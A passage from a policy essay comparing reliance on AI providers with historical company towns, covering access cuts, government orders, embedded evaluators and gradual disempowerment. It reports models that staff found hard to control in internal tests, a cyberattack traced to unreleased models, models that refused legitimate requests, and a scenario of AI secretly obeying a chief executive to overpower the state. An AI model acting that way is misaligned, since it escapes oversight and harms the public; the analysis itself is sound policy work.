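People outside such a programme have no service to lose, but they can still fall behind. If a participant uses the model to fix widely used software, a bank outside the programme benefits too, but it must still check its own custom software with weaker tools.

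A provider can also release a model but restrict some of its abilities. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. In September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). An accountant could then use Astra without passing a test meant for security researchers.

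On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scoring nine points above Google's previous model. Only selected users could try it at the time, so most customers could not buy the highest-scoring model. Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A provider's choice of users matters most when the chosen firms compete with those left out. The provider could favour its investors or largest customers and call it caution. Publishing the criteria and letting anyone apply would make that harder. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can qualify for access to stronger cyber abilities, is closer to this approach than private invitations are.

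### Reasons and notice

| Change | Main reason | Notice | Access restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Commercial | None | Within 5 days, for paying users |
| Windsurf's supply of Claude | Commercial | Less than a week | After about 6 weeks, with a newer model |
| Khan's Microsoft email | Political | Unclear | No known return |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Political, after a dispute over safe uses | 3 days, then up to 6 months | No |
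| Fable 5 | Safety, by government order | None | After 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Safety, at government request | Limited from launch | After about 2 weeks |

These labels are approximate, because a single decision can have several reasons. Anthropic's restrictions on weapons were partly about reliability, and Lin saw the government's response as retaliation. A shortage of computing power may have influenced the Windsurf decision even if the planned sale mattered more.

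The protection that would help depends on why the provider changed or withdrew service. A duty to give notice, like the one considered for closed business accounts, would have helped Windsurf and the users of GPT-4o. It would not have helped Fable 5's users, because Anthropic had no advance notice to pass on. A customer worried about US government orders needs a model that already runs outside American control, such as an open-weight model on a local server.

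### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November 2026 some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop selling new frontier models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and that the stronger models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

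In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The company described such models as a normal part of research. Keeping every frontier model internal would be a much larger change.

Keeping a model internal would stop criminals from buying access to it, but the model itself would still pose a risk. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

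The gap between outsiders and the company would grow. Suppose a company's internal model is six months ahead of anything on sale, and the best open-weight model is four months behind the public frontier. Someone who relies on the open model is then ten months behind the company. If progress doubles in speed, those ten months cover as much improvement as twenty did before.

Mills reports that some people favour giving outsiders access through finished products for business, science and mathematics. A chemist might then get useful results without unrestricted access to the underlying model. But a supplier could keep the model for a product that competes with a firm like Windsurf, which needs the model to build its own. The provider would also decide which kinds of work got a product.

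### Users and large customers

Users who protested the loss of GPT-4o got it back quickly because OpenAI could restore it easily and many of them were paying. Protest on technical forums has had some effect at Anthropic too. Gergely's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* describes an experiment in which the company took its coding tool away from some subscribers and then restored it. He also reports that Anthropic banned some corporate accounts without warning.

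Customers have also won better terms. In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and models that refused legitimate requests. The data complaint was probably about Fable's rule that Anthropic must keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic had admitted that this rule hurt it with customers. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to keep large customers happy.

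Neither group had any say when the government suspended Fable 5. A business could cancel its contract with Anthropic, but doing so would not have changed the government's order.

### Governments as buyers

The US government has obtained more from AI providers than any other group has, though its purchases explain only part of this. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. At up to $100 million a year, that was about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the start of 2026 and less by the end of March, so the company could afford to lose it. The threat to its business with military contractors was far more serious. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

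The pressure showed other providers what could happen if they refused, but it did not make Anthropic drop its two exceptions. The Commerce Department, by contrast, used its power over exports to get early access to Anthropic's models within three weeks.

Governments elsewhere can't issue such orders to American companies, so they have to bargain as customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a court case takes time, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the day the order arrived, so having a second provider ready would protect European governments better.

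### Employees

AI companies need their researchers and cannot easily replace them, which should give those researchers unusual influence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. The letter may have made it easier for them to speak out, but Amodei had published a long essay on AI's dangers in January, so he might have spoken out anyway. The chief executives' public support also didn't bind their companies, and in November employees were still telling Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety.

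In March, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, against the Pentagon, but the court ruled against Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned publicly that more senior employees were more worried. Resigning makes it easier to speak freely, but it leaves one fewer critic inside the company.

So far, employees have drawn attention to the problem but haven't won a firm commitment. GPT-4o users got more from OpenAI in a day, but their request was much easier to grant.

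### Assessors inside the laboratories

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

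In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore cannot check much of the basis for METR's estimate.

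METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's work may have contributed to this decision, although Anthropic said it was based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Assessors have obtained information that customers and most employees cannot get or cannot publish. They would become more important if companies stopped releasing their strongest models, because outside researchers could not test those models. But the companies invited the assessors in, and they still decide whether to train or release a model. Redactions are another weakness, because the public cannot tell whether a removed passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company. A regulator could check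 this if it had the right to read the full reports.

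## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An assessor invited in by an AI company has less power than the courts and legislatures that intervened in several company towns. The table compares the six town cases with AI.

| Case | What the firm controlled | Leaving | Voice | Intervention | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullman | Jobs, homes, streets | Possible, but tenants feared for their jobs | Strike and boycott, both defeated | Court judgment, 1898 | Residents could buy their homes |
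| Appalachian coal camps | Jobs, homes, stores, often the police | Common between mines, hard for union members | Union, weak until 1933 | Federal labour laws, 1932–35 | Miners won lasting union contracts |
| United Fruit | Jobs, land, services | Easy, to coffee farms | Strikes won little | None; the company left in 1984 | Golfito lost jobs and services |
| Anaconda | Jobs, most main newspapers | Few other papers | Elections, an independent weekly | None; the company sold its papers in 1959 | Critical news appeared |
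| Chickasaw | Homes, streets, shops | Open road to Mobile | A lawsuit | Supreme Court ruling, 1946 | Visitors could hand out literature |
| Disney and Starbase | Local government | Workers can live elsewhere, neighbours stay affected | Few people can vote | Florida took over Disney's board in 2023 | The governor now appoints that board |
| AI providers | Access, prices, rules, answers | Easy for most individuals, expensive for many businesses | Customer protests, employee letters | EU switching rules, US orders on access | Data is easier to move, but access is still insecure |

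Workers who could leave had more protection for their pay than for their rights. Competition from other mines and from coffee farms helped their pay, but it did not help union members in counties where nearly every mine refused to hire them.

Interventions usually changed their target and little else. The sale of Pullman's houses didn't raise wages, and the Chickasaw ruling gave residents no vote. Help also came slowly, as it did for Pullman's tenants.

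Some cases fit these patterns badly. Pullman's workers lived beside a large city and should have had plenty of other employers, but they went on strike during a depression, when few firms were hiring. In Costa Rica, people on company land became better off than their neighbours without help from a court or a new law. Florida's takeover of Disney's district moved power to the governor, not to workers or neighbours.

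### Customers instead of workers

Most people who depend on an AI provider are its customers, so they risk less by protesting than the Pullman strikers, who gave up their wages and might have lost their homes. A customer who cancels a $20-a-month subscription loses access to a chatbot.

But one customer's departure also costs the provider very little. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions for a year, the provider would lose $240 million, less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue of $65 billion, and would save the cost of serving them. By contrast, a strike by all the workers at a mine stopped its entire output.

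AI also affects people who are neither customers nor workers. A job applicant rejected by an employer's model, for example, has no subscription to cancel. The applicant is more like Vernon's neighbours, who had no vote in the city.

### Leaving without moving house

A miner who moved to another camp had to find a new house, and his children had to change schools. An AI user can switch providers without moving home and, unlike the miner, can keep accounts with two providers at once and compare them.

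For individuals, the comparison with company towns is weakest here. It works better for businesses and employees tied to one provider.

### Competition and copying

Several providers sell models of similar quality, so the AI market looks more like a mining district than a single isolated camp. As in the coal districts, competition does little to change rules that every firm adopts.

AI customers have an alternative that miners never had, because an open-weight model, unlike a coal mine, can be copied and run by anyone with enough chips. This alternative depends on new open models continuing to appear.

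Copying also helps the companies that use AI in place of workers. Pullman had to recruit replacements for its strikers one at a time, but a company that uses AI can start another copy of the model whenever it has a free chip.

### When there is no outside

Each company town was part of a larger society that did not depend on the company. Pullman's tenants could look for rooms in Chicago, and the judges who ordered the company to sell its houses were not its tenants. If a whole society depends on AI, the judges, regulators and reporters who would have to restrain the providers may rely on the same models as everyone else.

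Countries faced a similar problem with undersea telegraph cables, which Britain dominated before the First World War. When the war began, Britain cut Germany's cables, so German messages had to travel by routes that the British could monitor or block. Other countries built their own routes, and radio later reduced everyone's dependence on cables.

Countries may keep some alternatives in AI too. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that AI is already developing at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. A government that loses access to one country's models can try another's. An individual who wants to avoid AI has less choice, because changing providers doesn't stop employers, banks and public offices from using it.

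### When a company no longer needs its workers

Firms that ran company towns needed the residents' labor, so they lost money when workers went on strike or quit. United Fruit built schools and hospitals partly for this reason. AI could remove that incentive by reducing the need for workers.

In the made-up United Fruit example, the company kept a plantation worker by providing a clinic and paying him $80 a month, at a total cost of $84. Now suppose a machine can do his job for $50 a month. The company saves $34 a month by replacing him and no longer needs the clinic. He can still threaten to leave for the coffee farms, but the company no longer wants to keep him. If the farms can rent the same machine, they will also offer him at most $50.

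In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They begin with large office-based companies and imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work 20 percent faster and 10 percent better. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee. In their scenario, most companies fire nobody at first. They hire fewer beginners, then none, and use a recession or a bad quarter to lay off the remaining junior staff. As the models improve, companies replace managers too, and eventually a few replace even their executives. Companies that prefer to keep their employees lose business to competitors that replace theirs with AI.

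Today, employers who want a difficult job done usually have to hire skilled people, which gives those people high pay and some influence. If AI can do the work, employers can buy the result directly, and skilled people lose that pay and influence. People who start with little capital then lose their main way of acquiring more.

Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine expect AI companies, and firms that use AI, to become as important to governments as oil is to Norway, where it supplies about 30 percent of revenue, and Saudi Arabia, where it supplies about 75 percent. A government that relied on these companies so heavily would earn little extra by educating its people or keeping them healthy. Citizens who paid little tax and did no work the country needed would have trouble demanding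 schools or welfare.

### Evidence from oil states

Economists call a similar problem in oil- and mineral-rich countries the resource curse. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

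Eibl and Hertog found that some autocrats, including Oman's, built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. People whose work a government doesn't need can still have leverage if the government fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would last, because a government with advanced AI could detect a revolt early and use cheap drones against it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would need far fewer if obedient AI systems did this work. Even the coal operators of Logan County had to find 25 deputies willing to drive out union organisers, and any of those men could have refused.

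The resource curse itself is in dispute. *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, a blog post by a former believer, discusses a 2009 paper by the economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad. Their work suggests that resource wealth goes with higher economic growth on average and may have no consistent effect on the quality of institutions. If Alexeev and Conrad are right, Drago and Laine lose much of their historical evidence, although their reasoning about incentives could still be correct.

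Norway shows that a country can have great resource wealth and still look after its people. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, so countries that would have to build those institutions afterwards have less reason to expect the same success.

### Could everyone lose control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further than Drago and Laine. It argues that humanity as a whole could lose control permanently, even if no AI system ever seized power.

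According to Jedlička's summary, AI replaces people in the economy first as workers and then as decision-makers. It produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. Governments come to rely on AI for administration, which is efficient but gives citizens little role. Changes in one area make changes in the others harder to resist, and institutions slowly stop serving people.

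Successful cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, because a society whose beliefs made people unable to work would have become poor or disappeared. If machines did the work, a society could adopt beliefs that were very bad for people and still have a growing economy.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's reply, objects that people would still own companies and other assets even if nobody earned a wage. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50 percent. The critic thinks most of the power would probably end up with a few people, who would be rich, well informed, and few enough to agree on limits before they lost control themselves. The critic guesses that, if researchers can make AI follow human intentions, a loss of control by all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power.

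This is a good reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but it offers little comfort to most people. United Fruit's shareholders kept their assets when Golfito's workers lost their jobs. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and owns $40,000 of shares returning 5 percent gets $2,000 a year from them, which would have to grow thirtyfold to replace the wage.

The critic also suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they appeared. This seems risky for workers, because each year of waiting could leave them with less leverage. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so. However, the paper overstates the resource curse by including Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of Oman's public services and its fall in child deaths.

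### Would wages and resistance protect people?

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that automation must make workers poorer. Workers who receive 60 percent of an output of 100 units get 60. If automation raises output to 140 and cuts their share to 50 percent, they get 70. The paper estimates that a lower share for labour would raise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined.

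The result assumes competitive markets and describes economies in which companies still need workers. Drago and Laine cite a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages eventually collapse as AI takes over more tasks. In another version, AI never learns to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. How workers fare therefore depends heavily on whether employers still need people for enough work.

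Jedlička objects that these accounts treat people as passive. They describe forces that mostly reinforce each other, but people have also resisted such forces. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI may displace highly skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise than those earlier workers were.

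These examples also show why timing matters. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. The screenwriters succeeded while the studios still needed them to write scripts. If AI had already been able to replace them, the strike would have cost the studios much less.

Votes do not depend on work in this way. A retired miner's vote counts as much as a working miner's, and Montana's voters raised the tax on mines in 1924 despite opposition from the company's newspapers. Drago and Laine accept that democracy can protect people, and think it is probably necessary to avoid the outcome they fear. But they worry that governments that no longer depend on voters for revenue or soldiers will have less reason to listen to them. They also want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, and to put it under individual users' control.

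### Could a provider outgrow the state?

Cotra asks whether a government could lose its leverage over an AI company. Governments will increasingly need AI to protect against other AI, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do or detecting automated fraud. They can choose between suppliers as long as the leading companies' systems remain similarly capable.

That could change if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and their models' ability doubles every year on some scale. The follower then has 84 percent of the leader's ability. If ability instead doubles every month, the same three-month gap leaves the follower with 12.5 percent.

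In Cotra's scenario, a country can defend itself against the leading company's AI only by using that same company's AI. The police and armed forces depend on this one company, whose models might secretly obey its chief executive. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

In 2026 the US government still had more power than AI companies, since a single order took Fable 5 off the market within a day. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is more likely than a company overpowering the state. If the government did nationalise a company, it might decide the models' goals.

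Cotra proposes that companies sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check that they did both. The first rule would stop a company from secretly pulling far ahead of its customers. But a company with a dangerous internal model would have to either sell it or give it up. Giving it up might be right, but the rule would have to prevent the company from selling it instead.

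Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want institutions to reform, perhaps by finding quicker ways to test drugs, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

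Kapoor and colleagues take AI-accelerated research seriously, but their first tests suggest that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but this finding concerned well-specified tasks, so both results can be true. Newer models may do better, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

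Institutions can slow AI most where its use depends on a hospital, a court or a regulator. They have much less effect inside an AI company, which can start using a new model as soon as it works. Cotra's scenario begins inside such a company. But even Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow the replacement of workers. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore more reassuring about workers' leverage over the next few years than about the risk of one company pulling far ahead.

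### Would fewer providers be safer?

Competition protects customers, but it may also make AI more dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that rival developers may neglect safety to release the next product sooner. Cotra thinks a close race leaves companies less time to make their models controllable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a small number of developers is also easier to supervise.

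*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, suggesting that the United States and its allies could eventually merge private frontier projects into one public-private partnership with priority access to the most advanced chips. The paper acknowledges that going from perhaps four projects to one would concentrate power and increase bureaucracy.

If four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. A single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below that figure, which might be easy without competitors to race against. But the lack of competitors could also make it careless, and nobody outside it would have a comparable model for checking its claims.

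*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that leading developers have an incentive to test too little and under-report risks to release models sooner. A merger would ease some of the pressure to release quickly, but it would also leave fewer competitors who might expose a problem. If the only provider had to withdraw its model for safety reasons, every customer would lose access at once.

AI developers could get some of the safety benefit of a merger while staying separate, which would let customers keep their choice of provider. Developers worry that competition regulators will punish them for working together, and Anthropic has asked for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Regulators could let companies share information about dangerous flaws while still forbidding agreements on prices. Governments can also set the same minimum safety standards for every developer, as the EU's AI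 Act does by requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

### Learning from famous towns

Dickinson (2024), in *Beyond Social Media Analogues*, cautions lawyers about comparisons like the one between company towns and technology firms. Judges considering the Florida and Texas social media laws drew on earlier cases about parades, leaflets in shopping malls and military recruiters at law schools. Dickinson thinks none of these fits a platform that does many different things. An AI provider is similarly hard to classify, because it can be a supplier, a publisher and a rule-maker for the same customer.

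Dickinson still thinks analogy is the right approach in nearly all cases and proposes new legal doctrines only reluctantly. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) also describes analogy as a normal way for policymakers to learn, but argues that the models they have inherited fit AI poorly.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons and repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about relying on a single case and a biased historical record. It also finds that a comparison can be useful without providing a policy to copy. For example, early plans for international control of atomic energy failed, but they show that governments have seriously considered giving up a great deal of sovereignty.

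Company towns offer many more cases than nuclear weapons do, but the famous towns are not typical. Suppose there were 100 towns and 10 had violent strikes. If historians wrote about 8 of those 10 and only 2 of the other 90, readers would find violence in 8 of the 10 towns they read about, although only 1 in 10 of all the towns had it.

This bias affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Boal's wage estimates cover West Virginia counties whether or not anything dramatic happened there, and the Costa Rican study relies on censuses. But Pullman, Matewan and Chickasaw are well known because of a strike, a gunfight and a lawsuit. Towns where people were fairly content left fewer records, and so did places like Gaventa's Appalachian valley, where people had stopped complaining. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often residents fought back and how often a court or legislature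 helped them.
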